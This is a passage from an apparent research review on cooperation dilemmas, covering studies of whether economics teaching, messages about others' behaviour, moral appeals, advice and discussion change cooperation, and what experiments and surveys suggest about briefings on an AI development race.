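If economics courses teach people to defect, the students who learn the most should cooperate the least. Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman tested this with 286 students at the University of Lodz in Poland. Each student had 10 tokens to spend on campus and could put any number in a common fund, which the university would double and divide equally. First-year economics students gave 4.72 tokens on average, second-year economics students 4.65, and first-year students of other subjects 6.31.

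The economics students also took exams with questions on game theory, and their scores on these questions were almost unrelated to their contributions (the correlation was −0.04 in the first year and −0.09 in the second). With about 100 students in each year, the study could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one. *Educated or Indoctrinated?* (2021), an earlier study of 206 graduates by Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman, also found no link between exam scores and giving, though this time the economics graduates gave more than the others.

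The exam results fit with the British experiment, in which people who knew that defecting paid them more still gave more than 60 percent of their tokens. However, an exam measures how well students can use the theory. A student with a poor grade may still have absorbed the message that sensible people look after themselves, and this message could affect everyone in the class equally.

*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes a study in which Girardi and three colleagues followed 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst through a semester of either intermediate microeconomics or nutrition. At the start and end of the semester, the students played games for real money and guessed what other players would do. The economics students were slightly less generous from the start, but the two groups changed by similar amounts over the semester.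 Girardi chose intermediate microeconomics because it exposes students to the textbook model of self-interested people more than any other course does. But most of these students had probably already taken introductory economics, so the study would miss any change that happened earlier.

The recent evidence that most favours an effect of training comes from Berlin. Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, analysed a 2010 experiment with 218 students in their first or final term of business administration or social work. In a dictator game, after adjusting for age and sex, first-term business students gave away a share of the money 11 percentage points smaller than first-term social work students did, and final-term business students gave a share 18 points smaller. First-term and final-term social work students differed little. Across all the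 games, Petersen and colleagues attribute the selfishness of final-term business students about equally to selection and training.

In one of Petersen and colleagues' games, a first player got €15 and passed some of it to the participant, who decided how much to pass on to a third person. When the first player passed on €12, new and experienced business students behaved similarly, at 9 and 11 points below the social work students. When the first player passed on only €5, the new business students were 3 points below and the experienced ones 15. Petersen and colleagues think the training made students more willing to follow a selfish example. If so, a lesson on self-interest might do little harm among careful developers but make people react more strongly when they see a rival rush.

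The comparison is limited because the first-term and final-term students were different people. Students who disliked the business course may have left before the final term, and the final-term group was almost four years older on average. Petersen and colleagues found no difference in broad values between new and experienced students, which indirectly suggests that the generous ones were less likely to have dropped out.

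They also summarise a study that comes closer to a random experiment. In 2021 Chen, Lin and Wang compared students just above and just below the cut-offs in China's college admission system. These students are nearly alike, so whether they study economics is largely a matter of luck. Chen and colleagues found no difference between economics students and others in trust, dictator and ultimatum games.

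Among studies of whole courses, the Chinese study, the Massachusetts study and the part of the Zurich study that follows individuals deserve the most weight because they handle selection best. None of the three found a clear effect of training. Among studies of short lessons, the Santa Clara experiment deserves the most weight because it assigned the lessons at random, and it found a clear effect in three of the four games. These results are compatible if a lesson mainly affects decisions that people make soon afterwards in situations like the ones it covered. Simple comparisons of economics students with others, including the most famous ones, provide little evidence about the effects of teaching.

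### Do economics students expect less of others?

Frank and colleagues feared that students might learn to expect defection. Gerlach tested for this expectation among 165 students at a British university, 42 of them in economics. In the experiment, one player could offer another any part of £12. A third player, the judge, then either accepted the division and earned £7 or paid £2 to change it. Everyone played all three roles, and before making an offer they said how much they expected to receive from someone else.

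Economics students offered £2.83 on average, while arts and science students offered about £4.80. The two groups had almost the same idea of a fair offer (£5.06 for economics students and about £5.30 for the others), and they mentioned fairness about as often when explaining their choices. But economics students expected to receive only £2.88, while the others expected about £4.10. Gerlach estimates that this difference in expectations accounts for about 53 percent of the difference in offers.

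The average offer from all 165 students was about £4.28, so the other students' expectations were nearly right and the economics students' expectations were a third too low. Yezer and colleagues had argued that a course that makes students more cynical helps them if people really are less cooperative than the students had thought. In Gerlach's experiment, the cynical students were further from the truth. In the stag hunt, underestimating a rival's cooperation by this much could be enough to make a developer rush when the rival would probably have been careful.

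Economics students were also less willing to enforce fairness. As judges, they paid to change 16 percent of the offers they considered unfair, compared with 48 percent for arts students and 60 percent for science students. People who do less to punish cheating would be poor enforcers of an agreement, even if they never cheated themselves.

Expectations can't be the whole explanation, since they account for only about half of the gap even on Gerlach's estimate. Frank and colleagues asked students what they would do if they knew their partner would cooperate. In an advanced economics course, 18 of 31 students (58 percent) said they would defect, compared with 34 percent of other students. The question was hypothetical, with no money at stake, but like the fall in dictators' giving in Santa Clara, their answers suggest that some economics students care less about the partner or see nothing wrong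 in taking the extra money.

Gerlach questioned each student only once, so his study doesn't show whether students learned their low expectations in lectures or already had them. He asked about expectations before offers so that students would be less likely to report expectations that justified their own offer, but some may have decided on an offer as soon as they read the rules.

### From an economics course to a briefing on a race

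A briefing on a racing trap could be more harmful or more useful than a degree in economics, because it usually comes shortly before a decision and concerns the decision itself, as the lesson in Santa Clara did. Students in the Massachusetts study spent a semester on models of firms and consumers and then played games about sharing money. The lack of an effect there is therefore weak evidence that explaining the race table to a board an hour before it votes would do no harm.

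Executives and officials also differ from the students in these studies, since many have already studied economics or business. Students in Santa Clara who had taken economics or game theory were affected just as much as the others, so hearing the argument again may still affect executives and officials. Selection also matters, since new students of economics and business in Zurich gave less than other new students before attending any lectures. There may be fewer conditional cooperators among executives than among undergraduates, although none of these studies tested executives.

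The most important difference is probably what the teacher says. Students given the self-interest lesson learned to look for the choice with the highest payoff for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the race, that choice is always to rush, but in the stag hunt version it is to be careful if a developer trusts its rival enough. A briefing that explains the danger of rushing alone and ways out of the race, such as inspections and penalties, might therefore have the opposite effect, even on a purely self-interested audience.

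A good briefing would also describe how people actually behave. Yezer and colleagues point out that economics courses cover the gains from trade as well as self-interest, and that many students arrive believing that every deal has a winner and a loser. Ifcher and Zarghamee recommend that teachers explain when the assumption of self-interest fails and give examples. But their own lesson on how people play didn't increase cooperation, so accurate examples may only keep a lesson from doing harm. Some teaching, such as lessons in social responsibility for schoolchildren, aims directly at cooperation, but a government adviser can't easily present a lesson in good character as an analysis of a race.

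Finally, each student in Santa Clara read the lesson alone and then played with a stranger who might have read a different one. Rivals in a race, by contrast, could attend the same briefing and make promises to each other there. The economics majors who defected so often when they could not make promises cooperated about as much as everyone else once they could promise to cooperate.

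## Messages about what other people do, and the chance to talk

An adviser who explains a racing trap usually describes the rivals too, often saying that they will rush or already are. Conditional cooperators who believe this may stop being careful. Outside the laboratory, researchers have tested the effects of claims about other people's behaviour in studies of donations, theft, bribery and climate change.

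### Two true figures about donations

Frey and Meier (2004), in *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, ran an experiment using the University of Zurich's donation forms. They told 1,000 randomly chosen students that 64 percent of students had given to the two funds in the past, and told another 1,000 that 46 percent had. Both figures were true, since the first came from a recent semester and the second was a ten-year average. Most other students past their first year got no figure.

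Of the students who saw the high figure, 77.0 percent gave to at least one fund, compared with 74.7 percent of those who saw the low figure and 72.9 percent of those who saw none. The 2.3-point gap between the high-figure and low-figure groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). More than half of all students had given every time before and about 10 percent had never given, and neither group reacted much to the figures. Once Frey and Meier took each student's past giving into account, the gap was 4.6 points and statistically significant. The effect is probably real, but it comes from a minority of undecided students.

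The low figure did not reduce giving compared with no figure, even though it was lower than the 57 percent of fellow students that students expected to give when Frey and Meier asked them to guess. An adviser who truthfully says that fewer than half of developers are careful might therefore do no harm, at least if the audience already suspected something similar.

The experiment also shows that asking people what they expect can be misleading. Students who expected others to give gave more themselves. Based on that relationship alone, raising a student's expectation from 46 to 64 percent should have raised the chance of a gift by 11.5 percentage points, more than twice the effect that the figures had. Generous students probably assumed that others were like them, which would explain part of the link. Gerlach's estimate that low expectations explain about half of economics students' smaller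 offers may be too high for the same reason.

Frey and Meier suggest that people might follow others' example to conform to a norm, to return their generosity, or because they see the gifts as evidence that the fund is worth supporting. The last reason would also apply to a race, where a developer that learns a rival is rushing could conclude that the prize is large or the danger small. News about rivals could matter more to a developer than news about other donors did to the students, because a careful developer may lose its market to one that rushes, while a student who gives loses nothing more if others don't.

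### Warnings that make an offence look normal

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues studied the theft of fossilised wood by visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona. They left marked pieces along the paths and counted how many disappeared while different signs were up. About 8 percent disappeared when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, compared with fewer than 2 percent when a sign simply asked visitors not to take any. By Cialdini's later account, visitors took about 3 percent when there was no sign, so the sign about past thefts was worse than none. The study counted pieces rather than visitors, and a few people could have taken several each.

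Messages about rising corruption can have a similar effect. In 2016 Ana Corbacho, Daniel Gingerich and two colleagues reported an experiment in a large household survey around San José, Costa Rica. They showed some randomly chosen respondents a display of the growing share of Costa Ricans who had witnessed corruption. They estimate that taking in this information made people 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would bribe a police officer. The survey measured what people were prepared to admit, not whether they paid bribes.

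Nic Cheeseman and Caryn Peiffer gave residents of Lagos, Nigeria, one of five messages about corruption or no message, then had them play a game for money in which they could pay a bribe. Most of the messages made no difference, and some made people more willing to bribe. Those who already thought corruption was everywhere were the most likely to respond this way. Even a message about progress against corruption may mainly remind them how much of it there is.

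Bribery resembles a race more closely than donating does, because an honest person in a corrupt system may lose out to those who pay bribes. People who hear that everyone bribes learn both that bribing is normal and that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Most briefings on an AI race likewise convey that racing is normal and that holding back is a disadvantage.

Information about others can also help when people underestimate each other's willingness to cooperate. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries, and 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that 43 percent of their compatriots would do so. In a separate experiment in the United States, Andre and colleagues told people how many Americans try to fight global warming, or think that people should. This raised their donations to a climate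 charity and their support for climate policies, most of all among people who were sceptical about climate change.

This correction could work only because the truth was better than people thought. If developers overestimate how careful their rivals are, an honest correction would make some of them rush. Saying in a survey that you would give up 1 percent of your income is also easier than doing it, so the real gap between behaviour and expectations may be smaller than 26 points.

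### How long a moral message lasts

An adviser can also say what people ought to do. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested several short messages on 320 students at Berkeley. In each of 20 rounds, two players each received 10 points and could put any number of them in a joint account. The experimenters multiplied the account by 1.4 and split it equally, so each point returned only 0.7 to the player who put it in. Two players who put in everything earned 14 points each, and two who put in nothing earned 10 each. Players changed partners every round within groups of eight.

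After round 10, every member of a group saw the same message. One message said that game theory assumes rational, selfish people who maximise their own payoffs, and that such a person would give 0. A second stated the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would like others to treat them, and a third stated the utilitarian rule that an action is moral if it maximises everyone's total payoff. Both moral messages added that this meant giving 10. A fourth suggested giving 10 but offered no reason, and a fifth was blank.

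| Message | Change in points given from round 10 to round 11 | Change in average from rounds 1–10 to rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Blank** | +0.54 | −0.82 |
| **Game theory** | −0.09 | −1.08 |
| **Suggestion** | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| **Golden rule** | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| **Utilitarian rule** | +2.50 | +0.37 |

Giving usually falls as such games go on, so a moral message that maintained average giving over the second ten rounds had helped. But the effect wore off, and by the last rounds the groups with moral messages did not give significantly more than the others. Over all ten rounds, groups that saw the utilitarian message gave significantly more than those that saw the blank one, while the difference for the golden rule could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

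The game theory message, the closest thing in this experiment to a lesson on the trap, had little effect. Groups that read it gave slightly less in the next round than groups that saw a blank screen (p = 0.09), and there was no significant difference over the ten rounds. A lesson on self-interest increased defection by much more in the Santa Clara experiment. But the Berkeley students had already played ten rounds, and their average gift had fallen to around 2 points out of 10, so the message could hardly reduce it much further. They had probably also worked out that they would do better by keeping their points.

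Dal Bó and Dal Bó suspected that the moral messages wore off because a disappointed player could respond to a selfish partner only by giving less. In a second experiment, with 136 students, players could also pay a quarter of a point to take away one point from their partner. The golden rule immediately raised giving by 3.11 points, and in the final round players still gave 1.93 points more than they had just before the message. With a blank message, giving fell slightly even though players could punish. Similarly, the words "I cheat" led Mieth's participants to cooperate more only when their partners punished cheating. Telling developers that racing is wrong may have little lasting effect unless somebody can penalise the ones who race.

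Two further experiments tested why the messages worked. In one, students knew that any other player had at most a 50 percent chance of having seen the same message. The golden rule raised giving by only 1.52 points, less than half its effect when the whole group had seen it, so part of its effect came from the belief that others would respond to it too. In the other, some students learned that their partner had seen only a blank message. The golden rule still raised their giving by 2.10 points, compared with 0.26 for a blank message, so it also changed what students wanted to do.

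These two results don't fully agree. The message had a larger effect when the partner had certainly not read it than when the partner might have. If the expectation that a partner had read it mattered so much, the effect should have been smallest when the partner had certainly not read it. The two experiments used different groups and differed in other details, so the sizes may not be comparable. Still, a moral argument seems to have more effect than a name like "Community Game", which made no difference in Mollerstrom's experiments when players had nothing to guess about each other.

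Moral appeals have worked poorly outside the laboratory. Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite three field experiments in which appeals to taxpayers' conscience had no effect on tax evasion. They suggest this may be because months can pass between an appeal and a tax return, and because people distrust moral advice from an authority that wants their money. Developers may similarly distrust a competitor's call for restraint.

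### A sermon on whales

Longer explanations might do more. *On Getting People to Cooperate When Facing a Social Dilemma* (Dawes, Shaklee and Talarowski, 1976) describes what is in effect a full lesson on a social dilemma, with a moral. In Eugene, Oregon, 143 people recruited through newspaper advertisements played once, mostly in groups of eight, and could not talk. If all eight cooperated, each got $2.50. Defecting paid $12 but cost every member of the group, including the defector, $1.50. A lone defector therefore got $10.50 and left the others with $1 each, and if everyone defected, nobody got anything.

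Half of the groups heard only the rules and saw the payoff table. The other half heard a speech of more than 900 words. The speaker explained how each whaler gains by killing another whale although all whalers lose if the species dies out, and went through the payoffs. The speaker also called defecting "exploiting" the group, urged the players to consider the ethics of their choice, and admitted that a cooperator might lose out to people who defected. In the groups that heard the speech, 37.2 percent defected, compared with 75.8 percent in the others. When Talarowski repeated the experiment with 56 students in Santa Barbara, using a similar game, the speech reduced defection from 46.4 to 32.5 percent.

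The speech halved defection, even though its listeners knew as much about the private gain as the other groups did. This gives some support to Dawes's view that people who think a dilemma through will find reasons to cooperate. But the speech combined a clear explanation with a good deal of pressure. Dawes and colleagues admitted that their participants may have simply done what the experimenter wanted, and compared them to the people in Stanley Milgram's experiments who obeyed orders to give electric shocks. They thought this didn't matter, because the participants had given in to a demand to be moral even though they could have made $8 more by defecting.

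It would matter to an adviser without an experimenter's authority. Dawes and colleagues also report that earlier attempts to introduce morality in one or two sentences had failed. The two-sentence messages in Berkeley worked for a while, perhaps because they named an exact amount to give.

### Advice from people who have already played

People facing a dilemma can often ask someone who has faced it before. Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006), in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, had groups of five play a public goods game for ten rounds in Auckland, Calcutta and Massachusetts. Each player had 10 tokens a round, and each token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. After the game, the members wrote advice for the next group. Each was paid half of what their own successor earned, which gave them a reason to take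 the task seriously.

In some chains of groups, each player read advice from only one predecessor. In others, all five players received the same sheet with all five pieces of advice. In a third kind, the experimenter also read the sheet aloud. Some groups got no advice.

| Advice | Average share of tokens given | Share given in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sheet for everyone, read aloud** | 64.4% | 46.1% |
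| **None** | 50.4% | 35.5% |
| **One predecessor's, private** | 47.8% | 24.1% |
| **Sheet for everyone, not read aloud** | 37.5% | 9.1% |

Reading the advice aloud, which should make it common knowledge, had a surprisingly large effect, given that players who only received a sheet also knew that everyone else had the same one. Most of the effect seems to have come from what people wrote. Where the experimenter read the advice aloud, nearly 60 percent of players told their successors to give all 10 tokens, and one warned that "Once one person starts cheating, it all breaks down." Where the sheet was not read aloud, nearly 40 percent recommended giving nothing, and contributions fell from 37.6 percent in the first generation to 15.4 percent in the third.

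To separate the two effects, Chaudhuri and colleagues gave eight new groups the same advice but read it aloud to only four of them. Those four gave 64.5 percent of their tokens and the others 51.5 percent, a 13-point gap about half as large as the one between the chains. The gap is also less certain than their statistical test suggests. They report a p-value of 0.0015, but with four groups on each side, a test of this type cannot give one below about 0.03 if it counts each group once, so they must have treated decisions within a group as independent. The evidence from the chains is fragile too, because only two chains used the sheet without the reading, and a few cynical advisers near the start of a chain could have lowered giving for everyone who came later.

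Each generation of players learned the game from people who had already played it, and what they learned shaped both their play and the advice they passed on. AI development is a small field where officials and executives often learn about racing from their predecessors and each other, so early descriptions of the race might last a long time.

Teachers who can choose which advice to pass on may be able to avoid the bad chains. In the 2010 version of *Breeding Cooperation*, an experiment on the same kind of game, researchers showed later generations only cooperative messages from earlier ones. This advice increased cooperation at least as much as letting players talk during the game. In the 2015 version, which combined advice with talk, cooperative advice raised contributions in the next generation and made what its members said to each other more cooperative.

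### Five lessons for eleven-year-olds

Caserta, Distefano and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the free-rider*, tested a longer course on 235 children in 17 classes at three schools in Catania, Sicily. Economics students taught seven randomly chosen classes five weekly lessons of about two hours each. The lessons covered responsible consumption, the environment, recycling, the careful use of resources, and solidarity, but not game theory. The children made posters and objects from rubbish, drew a cartoon of the ant and the grasshopper, and in the last lesson listed the problems of looking after something shared, such as a park or a water supply.

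Before and after the course, children in all 17 classes decided in secret how many of three slices of pizza, worth 20 cents each in vouchers, to put on a common plate. The experimenters divided the plate equally among all the children at the three schools. Caserta and colleagues estimate that the course raised the probability of contributing by about 19 percentage points; 60 percent of the taught children contributed, compared with 41 percent of the others. It raised the share of slices given by about 9 points, though this result is less certain. The effect came mainly from children with fewer than 25 books at home, whose probability of contributing rose by about 27 points. For the other children, the estimate was 8 points and not statistically significant.

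Between the two games, the share of slices given fell by about 14 points in the classes without lessons and by about 5 in the classes with them. The lessons prevented most of the decline but did not make the children more generous than they had been at the start. Caserta and colleagues suggest that children gave less the second time because they understood the game better. If so, lessons in social responsibility can partly offset the effect of noticing the private gain.

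The game was also not a social dilemma in Dawes's sense, because the experimenters did not multiply the slices on the plate. If every child gave everything, each would end up with three slices, the same as if nobody had given anything. Caserta and colleagues left out the multiplier to measure values rather than strategy. A child who gave up a 20-cent slice got back less than a tenth of a cent, and the group as a whole gained nothing. The result shows that lessons about norms can make children share more, but not that they help people escape a trap.

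### Ten minutes of discussion

Letting participants talk to each other has a much larger effect than only giving them messages. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma*, used the game that Dawes later combined with the sermon, and compared four kinds of groups. Some could not talk. Some talked for ten minutes about an unrelated question, the share of people at different income levels in Eugene. Some discussed the dilemma but could not ask each other for commitments. The rest discussed it, and then each member in turn had to say what they would do. Dawes gives the rates of cooperation in his review.

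| What the group could do | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| **No talk** | 30% |
| **Talk about incomes in Eugene** | 32% |
| **Discuss the dilemma** | 72% |
| **Discuss it, then announce a choice** | 71% |

Getting to know each other for ten minutes made almost no difference, while ten minutes on the dilemma itself more than doubled cooperation.

Many later experiments found the same. In 1995 David Sally combined more than 100 experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that letting people talk raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points or more. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of 45 results found an average effect of about one standard deviation, so a typical person who could talk cooperated more than roughly 84 percent of those who couldn't. The effect was much larger for face-to-face talk than for written messages, and it was larger in bigger groups. Few other interventions in this literature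 have nearly as large an effect, and none of the lessons or names described so far do.

People might cooperate after talking because they understand the dilemma better, or because they can promise each other to cooperate. The 1977 experiment seems to support the first explanation, since the required announcements did not increase cooperation beyond what discussion achieved. The sermon also supports it, since people who heard the sermon cooperated 63 percent of the time without talking, not far below the 72 percent for those who could discuss the game. Dawes and colleagues suspected that the gap arose because moral points have more force when people come up with them themselves, but they did not test the difference, because the two figures came from separate experiments.

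The announcements, however, were a poor test of promises. The experimenters required them, and every participant promised to cooperate, as a person who meant to defect would also do, so participants could not learn from them who would cooperate. Groups in the discussion condition could not ask for commitments, but a woman who argues that everyone ought to cooperate has more or less said that she will. Dal Bó and Dal Bó, summarising later research, report that talk increases cooperation mainly through mutual promises and by making people see themselves as one group.

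The economics majors in the experiment by Frank and colleagues presumably already understood the private gain from defecting. The chance to make promises still cut their defection by more than half, which better understanding can't easily explain. Together, the results suggest that explaining a dilemma can increase cooperation if the explanation has a strong moral element, and that the chance to make promises adds a lot more, especially among people who already know what they gain by defecting.

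Talking also exposes people to anger. In the 1977 experiment, participants warned each other that anyone who defected would have to live with it for the rest of their life, and some asked to leave by the back door afterwards. In a test run with public choices, three defectors stayed behind until the cooperators had presumably gone. Phillip Bonacich recorded players joking that they would push a defector down the stairs. Cooperation in his groups was above 90 percent, but he had no silent groups for comparison. Executives who have to meet their rivals again might feel some of this pressure.

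Discussion did not help participants spot the defectors. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee asked them to predict each other's choices, and their predictions were very poor. Talk seems to have raised trust in the group as a whole. This works well in a laboratory where cooperation is common, but a developer that trusts a rival after a good conversation might be trusting one that intends to rush, and it could lose far more than the $1.50 at stake in the experiment. Promises between developers would be safer if inspections backed them up.

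The laboratory result also depends on the kind of talk. If Balliet's finding about face-to-face discussion applies to AI, published statements and open letters would achieve less than meetings. Meetings between rival companies are harder to arrange, partly because competition law limits what they can agree on. Governments can meet more freely, and if only a handful were racing, they could all talk face to face, as the groups in Eugene did.

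## Experiments and surveys about an AI race

The groups in Eugene that reached cooperation through discussion were playing for a few dollars in a game unrelated to technology. Other researchers have run experiments that simulate a technology race, or surveys that present arguments about an AI race. Most studied how people behave in a race or what they think of one, and few tried explaining the trap to participants.

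### Two companies racing for a prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who had played a race online in pairs. Each player ran a company in a "technological race" against a "competitor". In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average and players could not time a final dash.

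Unsafe development also earned more points straight away. If both players chose Safe in a round, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a much larger prize of 100 points (worth £2), which the players split if they tied.

But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of a setback. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but a player who lost the race faced none.

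The maximum changes what kind of game this is. The table gives a player's average points in a nine-round race if both players stick to one choice.

| The player and the rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both always Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Always Unsafe against always Safe** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Always Safe against always Unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

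When the maximum risk is 10 percent there is no trap, because two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe. At the higher maximums, the four outcomes form a stag hunt. If players had to make one choice for the whole race, Safe would be the better choice only for a player who was at least 68 percent sure that the rival would choose it too when the maximum was 60 percent, but only 3 percent sure when it was 90 percent. Players could also choose Unsafe in only a few rounds, which is much more tempting. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize, and it earned about 99 points on average even at the highest risk.

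Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and players with more taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to be more likely to rush. But players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and those who had picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to rush.

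They then added the group with a maximum of 10 percent, where players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That gap is hard to interpret because the new group played later and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum of 60 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han also searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. By one of their estimates, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after the rival played Safe would choose it about 70 percent of the time after the rival played Unsafe. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the effect is about half as strong and just short of statistical significance.

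The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives people to rush, is weaker. Being a step ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. Even then, the effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead, if anything, rushed more.

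Fernández Domingos and Han did not teach any players about the racing trap. Players had to pass a test on the rules, and 27 people had to leave after failing it five times, but the instructions did not point out that both players could end up worse off by rushing. Every group read the words "race" and "competitor", so the experiment can't measure the effect of those words.

In the experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no difference, but the rival's last move seemed to matter a good deal. Telling people in a briefing that a rival is rushing may therefore affect them more than describing the danger.

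A lesson could also have helped some of these players earn more. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple policies and found that, with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only stable one is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always rushes, this policy earns about 17 points and always rushing earns 7, because a player who loses narrowly runs no risk of a setback. People who chose Unsafe more than half the time at that level of risk may have missed this or expected the worst of their rivals. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, the same lesson would have given selfish players a reason to rush.

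The danger in this game falls only on the player who takes the risk, whereas careless AI development could hurt everyone. A lesson about shared loss would therefore have been less relevant here than in a real race. Still, Fernández Domingos and Han could test teaching with a small change to the design, by giving a random half of the pairs an extra page that explains the trap.

### Articles about an arms race

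Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, had already tested how articles about an AI arms race affect public opinion. They told 2,000 Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. A second group read an article in which a senior national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two groups each read a warning that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

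On average, respondents then weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might worsen the arms race. They also weakly agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

Only the article with the Musk quotation shifted opinion, lowering agreement with more military investment by a reported 27 percent. Zhang and Dafoe do not explain what this is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of average agreement, which was already weak, the shift was small. None of the articles did much to change support for cooperating with China.

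The effect may also be fragile. The Hawking article warned of the same catastrophic war and changed nothing, so the warning alone can't explain the effect. With three articles and two statements, there were also six comparisons, any of which could have been significant by chance. Zhang and Dafoe report that people who read the Musk article were more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives. But the correlation between the two answers was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 among people who read no article, a difference that could easily arise by chance with about 500 people in each group.

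The article urging Americans to stay ahead made no difference either. The race argument may persuade few people, but the experiment can't show how the idea of a race affects people who have not heard it, because even the comparison group had just read that an arms race was beginning.

Several recent surveys measured opinion without testing a message:

- In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how important it is for their country to lead the world in developing AI. Only 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important.
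- According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, the public's view broadly matches the White House's description of a race for dominance.
- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules when they had to choose between the two.
- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, in which people generally preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones.

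People seem to want both safety rules and for their country to lead, and they may not notice a conflict until they are asked to choose. Zhang and Dafoe drew a similar lesson and suggested testing longer messages, such as videos, that explain how military investment makes cooperation less likely. In the seven-country survey, the preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable. Teaching people about the danger might strengthen that preference, but people who already prefer caution may also be quicker to see risks. These respondents also lost nothing by favouring safety, whereas a careful developer might.

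*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small pilot that tested a message with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. About half of them first imagined being the president of the United States. In the story, China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, China is about to hand its military over to the system, and all the president's advisers recommend an immediate attack.

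Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries over the next 100 years. Those who had read the story gave higher estimates for all four. Their estimate for mutual inspections of AI laboratories was 28 percent, compared with 23 percent among the others, and their estimate for a robust joint pause was 19 percent, compared with 13 percent. The combined result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.040). With so few participants, a repeat of the experiment could easily fail to find the effect.

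The pilot also asked people only to forecast an agreement, so it doesn't show how they would act on that forecast. Someone who thinks an agreement is more likely might be more willing to help bring it about, or might leave the work to others. And 38 percent of the people who read the story, probably eight of them, authorised the attack. A vivid description of a race's worst moment may thus make people more hopeful about treaties in general and still lead many of them to strike first in the scenario described.

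### Seeing the race from the other side

Political scientists have studied the security dilemma, which is similar to the racing trap, for much longer than the racing trap itself. As Yoder and Haynes describe it, states that mean each other no harm end up in conflict because they wrongly distrust each other. Each arms to protect itself, and the other sees a threat. This is a stag hunt in which fear causes the conflict, so the obvious lesson is to ask each side to consider the other's perspective.

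In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested how taking the other side's perspective affected members of the public in China and the United States. People in both countries reasoned as security dilemma theory predicts, and Chinese respondents did so more strongly. Perspective taking changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. The researchers concluded that scholars had overstated the benefits of empathy.

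The effect depended on what people already believed about the other country. An American who imagines how a large US AI project looks from Beijing may realise that China has reason to be afraid. She could conclude that the United States should reassure China, for example by offering inspections, or that a frightened China will speed up and the United States should do the same. In a stag hunt, correctly recognising a rival's fear can therefore be enough to make a careful developer rush. Croson's players, who defected more after predicting the other player's move, may have reasoned in a similar way.

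Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, came closer to teaching people about the trap itself. In surveys in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023, they prompted respondents to think about factors that theorists expect to ease a security dilemma, including economic interdependence and the fact that each side's fear increases the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced respondents' sense of threat.

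This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that telling people about the trap will help them escape it. But a survey prompt is a very short lesson, and Dawes and colleagues needed a long speech to change behaviour. A full explanation that included a way out might work better than a reminder that both sides are afraid.

Other studies of perspective-taking are more encouraging. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalyses survey data from China and the United States and reports that taking the other side's perspective made people less keen to escalate. The change had little to do with how people thought about the security dilemma, and nationalism was a more consistent predictor of hawkish views. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* reports mixed results from experiments in which nearly 5,000 Americans judged a treaty with China or India on climate change or nuclear proliferation,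 some after considering the foreign leader's point of view.

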